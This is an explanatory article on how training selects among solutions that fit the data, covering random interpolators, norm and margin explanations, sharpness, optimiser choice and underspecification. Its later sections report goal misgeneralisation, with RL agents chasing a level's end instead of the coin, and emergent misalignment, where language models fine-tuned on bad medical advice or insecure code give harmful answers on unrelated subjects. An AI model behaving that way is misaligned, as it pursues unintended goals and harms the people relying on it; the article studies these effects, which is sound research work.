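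A classifier's error depends only on its overlap with the true direction. The overlap is the cosine of the angle between θ and θ*. For the two clouds, the error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds √λ times the overlap. With λ = 1, an overlap of 1 gives an error of 16%, the lowest possible, and an overlap of 0 gives 50%.

Their main theorem is a large-deviation principle, a statement about how quickly unusual outcomes become rare. If α is small enough for the given λ, there is a typical overlap x*, and the fraction of interpolators with an overlap in a range away from x* is approximately e^(−cd), where the positive constant c depends on the range. If c were 0.01 and d were 3,000, about one interpolator in 10¹³ would fall in that range. Nearly all interpolators in these models therefore have almost the same error, which is not necessarily low.

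A rough calculation for small α shows why it may be high. A random unit vector has a component of about 1/√d along any given input, with either sign. Fitting that example fixes only the sign, which raises the average component on the correct side from zero to about 0.8/√d. Over n examples, these components add up to a vector of length 0.8√α along the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. The rest of the interpolator is arbitrary and perpendicular to this vector. With α = 0.1, the part determined by the data has a length of about 0.25, and the arbitrary part has a length of 0.97.

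The sum of the labelled inputs is a fairly good guess at the true direction, because the noise partly cancels. Its overlap is about √(αλ). The typical interpolator contains only a short piece of it, so its overlap is about

0.8√α × √(αλ) = 0.8α√λ.

For α = 0.1 and λ = 1, the sum has an overlap of about 0.3 and an error of about 38%, while a typical interpolator has an overlap below 0.1 and an error of about 47%. With 300 examples in 3,000 dimensions, the sum usually classifies all of them correctly, so it is also an interpolator, but an extremely unusual one. Gradient descent from zero also avoids the arbitrary part of a typical interpolator's weights, because its weights stay in the span of the training inputs.

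Chen and El Alaoui compared typical interpolators with those found by two efficient algorithms, in simulations with d = 3,000 and λ = 1. The first algorithm was gradient descent on the logistic loss. The second, which they call a linear program, finds the direction closest to the average labelled input among those that classify every training example correctly. They ran 20 trials for each value of α, from 0.01 to 1. For both models of the data and at every α tested, both algorithms came much closer to the true direction than a typical interpolator, so only an exponentially small fraction of interpolators are as good as the ones these algorithms find.

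Theory supports the comparison in a more restricted case. For the model with one cloud, the linear program's overlap is of order √α, while a typical interpolator's is at most of order α. If α = 0.01, these orders are 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants. The result for the linear program holds as the required margin goes to minus infinity with λ fixed. A negative margin allows training examples to lie on the wrong side of the boundary by up to a given distance, so in this limit almost any direction counts as a fit. The simulations required a margin of at least zero, and they show that the advantage also exists for classifiers that fit every example.

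### The disagreement about linear classifiers

Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney (2020), in *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, had reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They sampled interpolators at random, using an algorithm that stays among the classifiers that label every training example correctly. Their main examples were linear classifiers of 784-pixel images. With 350 training images of the digits 0 and 1, nearly all of the 10,000 interpolators they drew scored at least 95% on test data. For shirts and trousers from Fashion-MNIST, about 60% reached that level and nearly all reached 92%.

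Theisen and colleagues also constructed interpolators with almost 100% test error by adding artificial examples designed to mislead the classifier. The typical interpolator is far more accurate than these, which supports their criticism of judging a class by its worst interpolator. Their findings and Chen and El Alaoui's can both hold for the same data, because Theisen and colleagues define good classifiers relative to the worst case, while Chen and El Alaoui define them relative to what efficient algorithms find.

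Theisen and colleagues analysed the model with two clouds and concluded that typical interpolators come close to the best achievable accuracy. Chen and El Alaoui found that this argument relies on an assumption about the dot products between training inputs that holds only if the distance between the clouds grows with the dimension d. If λ stays constant as d grows, the assumption fails and good interpolators are exponentially rare. Both groups agree that typical interpolators perform well when the signal is strong.

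In Chen and El Alaoui's equations, the error of a typical interpolator falls as the signal gets stronger. For two clouds at α = 0.1, it is about 47% at λ = 1, 20% at λ = 25 and 7% at λ = 100. (They prove the equations only for α below a threshold whose value they don't give.) The sum of the labelled inputs would have an error below 0.01% at both λ = 25 and λ = 100. Typical interpolators can therefore have a low error while a simple algorithm remains far better. Telling a 0 from a 1 is an easy task with a strong signal, so the high accuracies on MNIST don't conflict with the theorem.

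### What would settle the matter for large networks

The number of training examples alone doesn't explain why the experiments disagree. Yang and colleagues found that typical solutions had an advantage on handwritten digits with only 250 training images, while Pakman and colleagues still found a disadvantage with 600. Yang's network had just 362 parameters. The ratio of examples to parameters better separates the network experiments that found an advantage from those that found a disadvantage.

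| Experiment | Examples per parameter | Typical interpolators compared with trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein, LeNet | below 0.004 | worse |
| Pakman and colleagues | 0.0002 to 0.008 | worse by 5 to 30 points |
| Zhang, spirals | 0.16 to 0.34 | better by 9 to 12 points |
| Yang and colleagues, digits | 0.7 | as good or better |
| Chen and El Alaoui, linear, λ = 1 | 0.01 to 1 | worse |

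The linear calculation suggests a reason. When there are few examples per parameter, most of a random interpolator is arbitrary, so an optimiser that leaves out the arbitrary part has a large advantage. The arbitrary part shrinks as the data determine more of the parameters. Chen and El Alaoui expect the gap to vanish in their models as α grows. They also argue that the theorem of Harel and colleagues on random interpolators of noisy data belongs to this data-rich case. The theorem requires the number of examples to exceed roughly the fourth power of the number of units in the target network, which is about the square of its number of weights.

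The ratio isn't a complete explanation, because the linear classifiers do worse even at one example per parameter when the signal is weak. In a neural network, many parameters may also have no effect on the function, so their number is a poor measure of how much the data leave undetermined. The quality of the optimiser also matters. Peleg and Hein improved SGD by almost 13 points just by changing its starting weights, a larger gain than the advantage Zhang found for typical solutions.

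For larger models, the evidence that trained networks resemble randomly sampled ones is indirect. Yoshida and colleagues cite experiments from 2019 and 2021 in which SGD behaved much like sampling uniformly from the networks that fit the training data exactly. Peleg and Hein object that one such argument, by Mingard and colleagues in 2021, relies on an approximation that requires infinitely wide networks.

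Researchers still need to measure how test accuracy is distributed among interpolators of a standard network with real-valued weights, when those weights are drawn from the distribution used to initialise training. They would have to do this for training sets of increasing size and compare the results with those of a well-tuned optimiser on the same data. If the typical accuracy rose to match the trained accuracy, and the ratio of their errors also approached one, the architecture would be enough to explain generalisation at that scale. Some other studies measure only how much of the weight space has a low training loss, which can't answer the question because it doesn't separate solutions that generalise well from those that don't.

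Nobody can yet make this measurement for a large network, but a partial test would take less computation. One could start at a trained network and change its weights at random, accepting only changes that preserve the fit to the training data and weighting them by the distribution used to set the initial weights. If the test accuracy fell steadily, the trained network would have been better than its typical neighbours, and the optimiser would be responsible for finding it. If the accuracy stayed the same, the result would be harder to interpret, because the random changes might not have left a small region of good solutions.

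## Does a smaller norm or a wider margin predict accuracy on new data?

Even when a training method reliably finds the solution with the smallest norm or the widest margin, that solution can predict badly on new data. In linear models, its accuracy depends on the correct function and on the noise, so no norm is best for every problem. Experiments on neural networks haven't found a measure that is always best either.

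### Where ℓ1 and ℓ2 change places

If the training answers contain no noise, the true weights w* fit them exactly, so the smallest-norm interpolator has a norm no larger than that of w*. Few wrong interpolators have a smaller norm than w* when its norm is small, but many do when its norm is large, and the smallest-norm rule ranks all of those above w*.

With 1,000 independent Gaussian features of equal variance and 500 training examples, the minimum-ℓ2 solution loses on average half of the squared length of the true weight vector w*, whether w* is sparse or dense. The minimum-ℓ1 solution recovers w* exactly if only 50 of the true weights are nonzero.

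*Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (Varma and Hassibi, 2025) derives equations for the risk of many such rules when n and p are large. The table gives the resulting excess risks for n/p = 0.5. The nonzero true weights are Gaussian, scaled so that always predicting zero has an excess risk of 1.

| True weights | Standard deviation of the noise | Minimum ℓ1 | Minimum ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
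| 5% nonzero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 30% nonzero | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| 30% nonzero | 0.7 | 1.26 | 0.99 |
| all nonzero | 0 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

The ℓ1 rule is more accurate on the sparsest target and less accurate on the dense one. The two middle rows have the same kind of target, but more noise reverses the ranking and makes the ℓ1 solution worse than always predicting zero. So a norm that suits the target doesn't guarantee accuracy on new data when the model also has to fit noise.

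The same thing happens with the ℓ∞ norm, which seems the natural choice when every true weight is +1 or −1. Varma and Hassibi found that with a noise level of only 0.3, the minimum-ℓ∞ solution for such weights did worse than both the ℓ2 and ℓ3 solutions. Without noise, the minimum-ℓ∞ solution recovers the weights once n exceeds half of p.

### The best convex criterion for a given target

Varma and Hassibi also asked which criterion would be best for someone who knew the distribution of the true weights. They considered every rule that minimises a sum ψ(w₁) + … + ψ(wₚ), where ψ is convex. Let δ = n/p, let σ² be the noise variance, and let the features be uncorrelated with equal variance. No rule of this kind can have a population risk below the value of α² that solves

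α² = δσ²/(1 − δ) + δ(1 − δ)/I.

Here I is the Fisher information of a true weight plus Gaussian noise of variance α²/δ. Fisher information measures how sharply a probability density changes. The density of sparse weights has a narrow peak at zero, which raises I and lowers the limit.

If the true weights are Gaussian with variance 1, the equation has an exact solution, and the minimum-ℓ2 interpolator attains it. Its excess risk is

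σ²δ/(1 − δ) + (1 − δ).

The first term comes from fitting the noise and grows with more data, while the second is the part of the signal that the data leave undetermined. With 1,000 weights and a noise level of 0.7, the sum is lowest at 300 examples, where it is 0.91, and reaches 4.51 at 900 examples. Even the best criterion in this class therefore improves on always predicting zero by only 9%, because it still has to fit the training data exactly.

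For other targets, Varma and Hassibi construct a criterion that attains the limit if the density of the weight plus noise is log-concave (its logarithm curves downwards everywhere). When 30% of the weights are nonzero, the best criterion resembles the ℓ1 norm with its corner at zero rounded off. As the noise increases, the best criterion approaches the squared ℓ2 norm.

When features have unequal variances, the best rule for Gaussian weights multiplies each squared weight by v/(v + σ²/(1 − δ)), where v is the variance of that feature. With δ = 0.5 and a noise level σ of 0.7, this factor is 0.80 for a feature of variance 4 and 0.09 for one of variance 0.1. The rule therefore penalizes large weights on low-variance features only lightly, so it fits the noise mainly through those features, which have little effect on predictions. At a noise level of 0.3, the factors are 0.96 and 0.36, which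 makes the rule closer to the ordinary ℓ2 norm.

To use these results, you need to know the noise level and the distribution of the true weights. Nobody knows either for a neural network, where it isn't even clear what the true weights would be.

### A margin that hardly depends on the labels

In classification, theorists often explain accuracy by the margin. If R is the length of the longest input and γ is the Euclidean margin, the usual bounds limit the error to roughly

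R / (γ√n),

leaving out constants and smaller terms. A wide margin gives a useful guarantee when R/γ is much smaller than √n.

In a highly overparameterised model, this ratio can be uninformative. Suppose n training inputs of length R are all perpendicular to one another. The sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, is a vector that classifies every example correctly with a margin of R/√n, whatever the labels are. The bound on the error rate is then 1, which no error rate can exceed anyway.

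An example shows how far the bound can be from the actual error. There are 1,000 training examples, and the label is the sign of one strong feature with variance 1. Another 100 million weak features have a total variance of 19,000 and contain no information about the label. The maximum-margin classifier gives the strong feature a weight of about 0.04 and uses the weak features to make its output exactly +1 or −1 on every training example. On a new input, the weak features add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.003.

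| Measure | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 4.43 | 4.36 |
| Bound on the error | 98% | 100% |
| Actual error | 2.4% | 50% |

The margin is less than 2% wider for the true labels, although the classifier trained on them is right almost every time.

The same model is nearly useless for regression, where the task is to predict the label as a number. Its outputs on new inputs are about 0.04 times the strong feature, so they usually have the correct sign but are far too small. Its mean squared error is 0.94, compared with 1 for always predicting zero and 0.36 for the best linear predictor.

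Muthukumar and colleagues proved general versions of these effects in later work. With enough overparameterisation, every training example becomes a support vector, and the maximum-margin classifier is the same as the minimum-norm interpolator of the labels. In some of these models, its classification error goes to zero while its squared error approaches that of always predicting zero. So whether the smallest norm is a good choice can depend on how one scores the predictions, even with the same data and fitted weights. Known margin bounds don't explain why the classifier does well in these cases.

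### Image classifiers trained under different norms

Azizan and colleagues compared norms in neural networks by training with mirror descent and changing only the potential. Every network fitted its training data exactly. On MNIST, the potentials based on the ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ3 and ℓ10 norms all gave a test accuracy of around 99% or higher. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies differed clearly. The ℓ10 potential, which stands in for ℓ∞, gave the highest test accuracy from all eight starting points, and the ℓ1 potential gave the lowest.

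Their measurements are also evidence against the idea that a small Euclidean norm generally indicates a good solution. For each of the eight starts, the squared Euclidean distance from the start to the ℓ10 solution was 11 to 12 times that to the SGD solution, yet the ℓ10 solution classified new images better. The ℓ1 solution was also farther from the start than the SGD solution, but it classified new images worse.

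Later results make the success of ℓ∞ look less general. *A Unified Approach to Controlling Implicit Regularization via Mirror Descent* reports the following test accuracies for the same type of network on CIFAR-10.

| Norm used in the potential | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ℓ1.1 | 92.63% |
| ℓ2 (SGD) | 93.90% |
| ℓ3 | 94.01% |
| ℓ10 | 93.55% |

Here ℓ10 does worse than SGD. The ℓ3 potential did best on all four network types, but on this one it beat SGD by only 11 of the 10,000 test images. The norm closest to ℓ1 came last in both sets of experiments, so a preference for sparse weights seems to suit these networks and images poorly. Varma and Hassibi began their analysis partly to explain the 2021 ranking, and they consider how it depends on the data and the architecture an open problem.

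### Norm against sharpness

The sharpness of a minimum is the largest curvature of the training loss in any direction at that point. Neural network solutions that fit the data equally well can differ in sharpness, unlike those in linear regression, so researchers can test whether flat minima generalise better.

The learning rate η limits how sharp the final solution can be. Along a direction with curvature s, a gradient step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηs. If s exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the weights overshoot the minimum by more at each step. Apart from exceptional cases, gradient descent can therefore settle only where the sharpness is at most 2/η, which is 20 for η = 0.1.

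*Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) examines how this limit interacts with the preference for small norms. The basic experiments trained networks with three layers of 200 units on 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. In each comparison, all runs used full-batch gradient descent from the same starting weights, but with different learning rates.

Below a critical learning rate, changing the learning rate η hardly affected the ℓ1 norm or the sharpness of the final network. Above it, as η increased, the norm rose and the sharpness fell roughly as 2/η. The critical rate was about 2 divided by the highest sharpness that would be reached during training with infinitely small steps. The same trade-off appeared with other architectures, including a vision transformer, and with the ℓ2 norm.

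Raising the learning rate above the critical rate always lowered the test loss, even though the norm increased. On the MNIST subset with squared loss, the test loss rose again at the highest rates, so the best network had neither the smallest norm nor the lowest sharpness. This rise was weaker on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy loss and absent on CIFAR-10 with squared loss. These runs show that a smaller norm doesn't predict a lower test loss across learning rates, but they don't prove that lower sharpness caused the improvement, because changing the learning rate alters the whole path of training.

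The paper also analyses a model simple enough that both quantities can be calculated. The model predicts w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂ + …, so the squares of its parameters act as the weights of a linear model. The table compares three solutions for the training input (1, 2) with answer 5, using half the squared error as the loss. The last column assumes that the true weights are (1, 2) and that new features are uncorrelated with a mean square of 1.

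| Weights of the linear model | ℓ1 norm | Sharpness | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 40 | 1.25 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 36 | 0 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 20 | 20 |

*Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* proves that, for any single training example with positive inputs, the smallest norm puts all the weight on the larger input and the lowest sharpness puts it all on the smaller one. It also shows that neither extreme minimises the expected error under one simple data distribution. The smallest norm does better than the lowest sharpness in that regression problem, but worse in a similar classification problem. The best choice also depends on the correct function, since (5, 0) would be the perfect answer if those were the true weights.

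In other models, the preferences for flatness and for a small norm agree. If a model computes a number as the product uv of two parameters, the sharpness at an exact fit is u² + v², which is the squared ℓ2 norm of the parameters. An experimenter who found that flat solutions predicted well in such a model couldn't tell whether flatness or the small norm was responsible. Similar overlaps might explain why some studies link flatness to accuracy while others find little correlation or find that sharper minima are more accurate. Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can also change its sharpness without changing its function, so sharpness alone can't determine accuracy.

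### Which margin suits the classes?

The optimisers used for language models favour margins measured in different norms. Kim, Song and Yun (2026), in *From Geometry to Generalization*, calculated how this affects accuracy on new data. They compared Adam and Muon with row-normalised gradient descent, which divides each class's gradient by its length before taking a step.

The classifier is linear, has one weight vector per class, and predicts the class whose vector has the largest dot product with the input. Each class has a centre drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, and its examples scatter around that centre. The number of classes grows in proportion to d. If the examples scatter equally in all directions, the centre is close to the ideal weight vector for its class.

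Row-normalised training approaches the directions of these centres. Full-batch Adam without its stability constant keeps only the signs of their coordinates, so it would turn a centre at (3, 1) into the direction (1, 1). In high dimensions, its weight vectors are on average about 37° away from the centres. An exact version of Muon also distorts the directions, because it makes all the singular values of the weight matrix equal. With twice as many classes as dimensions, its weight vectors are on average about 21° away from the centres.

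Small differences in angle can have a large effect in this model. If r² is the variance of the test noise in each direction, the error of a classifier whose vectors are at an angle θ to the centres is roughly

exp(−d cos²θ / 4r²),

leaving out factors that change more slowly. For d = 500 and r² = 5, Adam's angle of 37° gives about 8,800 times as many errors as an angle of zero. All three error rates go to zero as d grows, but they do so at different exponential rates.

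Kim and colleagues tested the prediction on 30 random datasets with 60 classes in 20 dimensions. The row-normalised methods had the highest accuracy on all 30. The researchers chose each method's learning rate on the same examples they used to measure its accuracy, so the sizes of the gaps may be somewhat unreliable. The methods ranked in the same order by average accuracy when the researchers varied the noise, the number of classes and the size of the training sets.

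Adam can be more accurate than row normalisation when some coordinates are much noisier than others. The ideal classifier gives the noisier coordinates less weight, and Adam partly does this by making the coordinates of each weight vector more equal. For example, suppose the class centres have variance 5.5 along a tenth of the coordinates and 0.5 along the rest, and the noise variances are a mixture of this pattern and equal variances. According to the theorem, Adam is more accurate once the pattern makes up more than about 48% of the mixture.

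This advantage depends on the coordinate axes. Applying the same random rotation to all the inputs leaves the classes exactly as easy to separate, but row normalisation then does better again. In simulations where the noise followed the pattern completely, Adam did better on all 30 datasets before a rotation and worse on all 30 after it.

The effect was much smaller in a language model. Kim and colleagues took a trained model with 58 million parameters, replaced its last layer with zeros and retrained only that layer. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. On held-out text, perplexity averaged 28.65 with row normalisation, 28.70 with Muon and 28.72 with Adam. Row normalisation had the lowest perplexity in all five repetitions, and also in a model with 134 million parameters, but the differences were at most about 0.3%. These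 results support the predicted direction but give little reason to expect a large gain in practice. They don't show what would happen if the optimisers trained all the layers.

### Fitting the norm to the problem

Defenders of norm-based explanations can reply that the same norm need not work everywhere, and that a norm is useful if it suits the architecture and the data. Vaswani and colleagues make a similar argument for linear classifiers, and call the usual focus on the ℓ2 margin arbitrary.

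Vaswani and colleagues propose an alternative to the ℓ2 norm that measures the size of w by its outputs on the training inputs. The square of this norm is the sum of (w·x)² over the training set. Unlike the ℓ2 norm, it doesn't depend on the units of the inputs. They show that this norm minimises an upper bound on the capacity of the classifiers. In an example with two Gaussian classes, it also gives a boundary closer to the best possible one than the ℓ2 norm does.

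But minimising this norm doesn't determine a single solution in an overparameterised model. The sum of squared outputs is smallest when every training output is exactly +1 or −1, and infinitely many weight vectors achieve that. Choosing among them requires another preference, such as keeping w in the span of the training inputs. In a synthetic classification problem, Vaswani and colleagues projected a solution found by AdaGrad onto that span and switched to gradient descent for the last quarter of training. This reduced the norm and raised the test accuracy from 64% to 66%.

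In regression without noise, the researchers could not find a quadratic norm that uniformly improved on ℓ2, even with full knowledge of how the features vary together. With noise, they could improve an upper bound on the risk, but the bound was too loose to lead to better solutions in their experiments.

The defence is plausible, but it implies that a small norm isn't a general cause of accuracy. The explanation now depends on how well the norm matches the correct function, which we can't judge without knowing something about that function. If people choose the norm only after seeing which model did well, no result could disprove the explanation, because some norm will always fit.

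A fair test would fix the norm in advance and then check whether it predicts accuracy on new tasks. Varma and Hassibi suggest a more practical approach: tune the potential, which determines the norm, like the learning rate. The norm would then be selected using held-out examples, so the choice would be reliable only for data that resemble them.

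## Which solution is chosen when new data differ from the training data

Held-out examples can help us choose between two models only if the models answer some of them differently. Researchers usually hold out a random part of their data, so these examples come from the same distribution as the training set. Suppose two classifiers disagree on one input in 100,000 from that distribution. A held-out set of 10,000 examples then has about a 90% chance of containing no such input. If people later use the classifiers on data where they disagree on 30% of inputs, their error rates can differ by as much as 30 percentage points.

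Inputs are out of distribution when they come from a different distribution than the training data. The choice among solutions matters most for these inputs, because the training loss and the usual test give little guidance. In linear regression, they correspond to inputs with a large component in the null space.

### Equal test scores, different models

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain. These models can have different training losses, and they don't have to fit the training data exactly. The paper argued that underspecification is common in deep learning and is a key reason models with good test scores behave badly in use.

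One way to look for underspecification is to train the same model several times and change only the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (September 2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, did this with Granite-Speech-2B, a language model that transcribes speech. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) six times on 460 hours of recordings from the LibriSpeech corpus. Every run began with the same weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the recordings and the dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

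The word error rates of the six models differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out LibriSpeech recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different corpus. The model with the lowest error rate on LibriSpeech had the highest on Common Voice. A larger version of the model, trained with three seeds, showed a smaller effect, with spreads of 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

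Part of the difference arises because Common Voice is harder, and error rates vary more when errors are frequent. To allow for this, Ginjala and colleagues divided the standard deviation across seeds by the average error rate. This ratio was 1.1% on easy LibriSpeech recordings, 4.7% on difficult ones and 18.6% on Common Voice, which suggests that the change of corpus matters more than difficulty. Most of the variation between seeds remained when dropout was turned off, so the main cause is probably the order of the recordings, although small differences in the GPU calculations may also have contributed.

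A larger test set doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of random seed. When Ginjala and colleagues expanded a test of accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the usual confidence interval for a single model became nine times narrower, but the variation between seeds hardly changed.

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, calculated how such variation affects comparisons between medical imaging methods. Let δ be the standard deviation of a method's score across seeds. Comparing one run of each of two methods adds 2δ² to the variance of the difference, however large the test set is. If δ is 1 point, a method that scores 1 point higher has about a 24% chance of actually being the worse one, even with unlimited test data. An advantage of 2.3 points reduces this chance to 5%. In their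 simulations with finite test sets, the advantage had to exceed 3 points. They took δ from studies with at most a few hundred test cases, so it may be smaller on larger datasets.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the speech experiment, different seeds led to different solutions, but training can also reach the same unwanted solution every time. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. One environment was CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin.

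Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on game levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end, so "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end. This behaviour was consistent across random seeds. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation, which occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward from the intended one.

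An agent that ignores the coin still often hits it by accident, so the raw success rate can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in this way collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small advantage could come simply from avoiding monsters and lava more often.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, so colour and shape predicted the reward equally well. They then offered the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, which means colour influenced it more than shape did.

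An algorithm can also favor the same solution when another fits the training data somewhat better. In a maze where the reward was always a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese at random places in a larger region around the corner. These agents still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large, even though looking for the cheese would have earned more reward.

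### Narrow and general solutions in language models

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict it. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) used this effect to study how training selects between two ways of generalising.

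The main dataset contained about 6,000 medical questions with bad advice as the answers. A model could fit it with a narrow solution, giving bad advice only about medicine, or with a general one, giving harmful answers on every subject. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the general solution. Adding good advice on other subjects didn't produce a useful narrow solution. The general misalignment remained when only a sixth of the data was bad advice, and by the time it disappeared, the model had almost stopped giving bad medical advice too.

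| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| Diluted about 1 to 12 with good advice on other subjects | below 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with a KL penalty on other subjects | up to 65% | 0% |

The method in the last row penalises changes in the model's answers on other subjects. It measures them with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two probability distributions p and q is

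KL(p, q) = the sum of p log(p/q) over all possible outcomes.

The divergence is zero only if the distributions are identical. Suppose the original model gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives each 0.5. The divergence of the fine-tuned model from the original is then 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Training with the penalty minimises

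loss on the bad medical advice + β × KL divergence from the original model on other subjects.

To obtain examples for the second term, Soligo and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the medical questions and answers for other fields, such as finance. They found that when the coefficient β was too small, the model could appear to have no general misalignment, but multiplying the fine-tuned parameters by a larger factor revealed it. The model had learned the general solution, and the penalty had only kept its effects small. With a larger β, scaling up the parameters no longer revealed general misalignment.

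They compared the two solutions in three forms. The simplest was a steering vector, a single vector added to the model's activations (its internal numbers) at one layer. The other two were LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32. A LoRA adapter adds the product of two small matrices to a frozen weight matrix, and its rank is the number of independent directions it can use.

Soligo and colleagues first compared the solutions' efficiency, meaning their ability to reach a low loss with a small parameter norm. They multiplied each solution's parameters by a range of factors and measured the loss on the medical training data at each resulting norm. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss. Even that loss was higher than the general solutions' loss.

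For stability, they disturbed the parameters x by replacing them with

√(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where y is random noise perpendicular to x. With ε = 0.6, for example, this keeps 80% of x and adds 60% of y. At every noise level, the loss of the narrow solution rose more than that of the general one. They also took models that had reached the narrow solution, removed the KL penalty and continued training. Both the steering vectors and the adapters went back to the general solution.

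### Whether the two solutions are really tied

Unlike interpolators in linear regression, the two solutions in the medical experiment had different training losses. The general solution had both the lower loss and the smaller norm. Minimising the loss alone would therefore have led to the same solution as also favouring small weights, so the experiment can't isolate an effect of the norm.

The models' return to the general solution supports this reading. The gradient is zero at a minimum of the training loss, so gradient descent stays there unless mini-batch noise pushes it out. The models left the narrow solution once the penalty was removed, so that solution was probably not a minimum of the loss on the medical data.

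It is less clear why giving bad advice about everything would fit medical data better than giving bad advice about medicine alone. One conjecture is that the narrow solution has to recognise medical questions and sometimes fails. Suppose it gives the next word of the bad answer a probability of 0.9 in 99% of cases, but 0.0001 in the remaining 1%. Its average logarithmic loss is 0.196. A general solution that always gives the word a probability of 0.85 has a lower loss, 0.163, because logarithmic loss is very large when the probability is close to zero. One objection is that language models recognise medical questions easily, so failures this severe may be too rare to matter.

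The comparison also doesn't prove that every narrow solution has a higher loss than the general one. Soligo and colleagues trained parameters at only one of the model's 48 layers, and the KL penalty influenced which narrow solution they found. With more trainable parameters, a narrow solution might fit the medical data equally well.

The norm is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. The general solution had the smaller norm, but its KL divergence from the original model was about twice the narrow solution's. This was true even on medical questions, where the penalty had not directly restrained the narrow solution.

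Theory also allows a solution to win with a higher loss if it is simple enough. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe a result from Bayesian statistics, where each region of the parameter space has a probability given the data. For a region around a good solution, the negative logarithm of its weight is approximately

n × loss + λ × ln n,

where n is the number of examples and λ measures the solution's complexity. A lower total means a higher probability. Suppose the intended solution has a loss of 0.100 and λ = 50, while a simpler, unwanted one has a loss of 0.101 and λ = 10. The unwanted solution remains more probable until there are about 527,000 examples.

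This might explain why the maze agents kept going to the corner when that no longer earned the most reward, although the result concerns Bayesian probabilities, not gradient descent. The medical case is worse because the unwanted solution has the lower loss. If that solution is also simpler, more examples of bad medical advice would only increase the preference for it.

### The case that data and pretrained knowledge decide

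If the loss favours the general solution, the optimiser's path should matter little. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice under 29 learning-rate schedules. Some lowered the rate smoothly, while others repeatedly raised and lowered it. None gave clearly better alignment on other subjects at a similar or lower training loss.

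A lower training loss generally went with worse alignment, but in some pairs of runs, the one with the lower loss also had the better alignment score, on a scale from 0 to 100. On a set of 24 questions, the largest gap in alignment score within such a pair was 16 to 17 points. On the largest question sets, with 200 and 320 questions, it was 1.5 to 4 points, so most of the original gap was probably due to chance.

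The result covers one model and one dataset, and every run started from the same pretrained weights. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues acknowledge that all the runs may have ended at the same minimum. The experiment is therefore evidence against using learning-rate schedules to change the outcome, but it doesn't test changes to the objective, such as a KL penalty.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue more directly that the training data determine how the behaviour spreads. Before fine-tuning a model, they averaged its activations on the training prompts. They then measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from this average. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts produced more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

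This correlation overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer where it was strongest. Still, it shows that the "general" solution isn't equally general across prompts.

The format of the data also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as computer code, and code as advice, without changing the content. On average, the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment than the advice versions. Code and advice also seem to lead to different solutions. In one model, the directions in activation space that they associated with misalignment had a cosine similarity of 0.77 between medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. These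 results limit the finding of Soligo and colleagues that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge to the same representation.

Even the length of the training answers can affect how a model behaves after fine-tuning. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to restore the model's alignment, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round made the model misaligned again.

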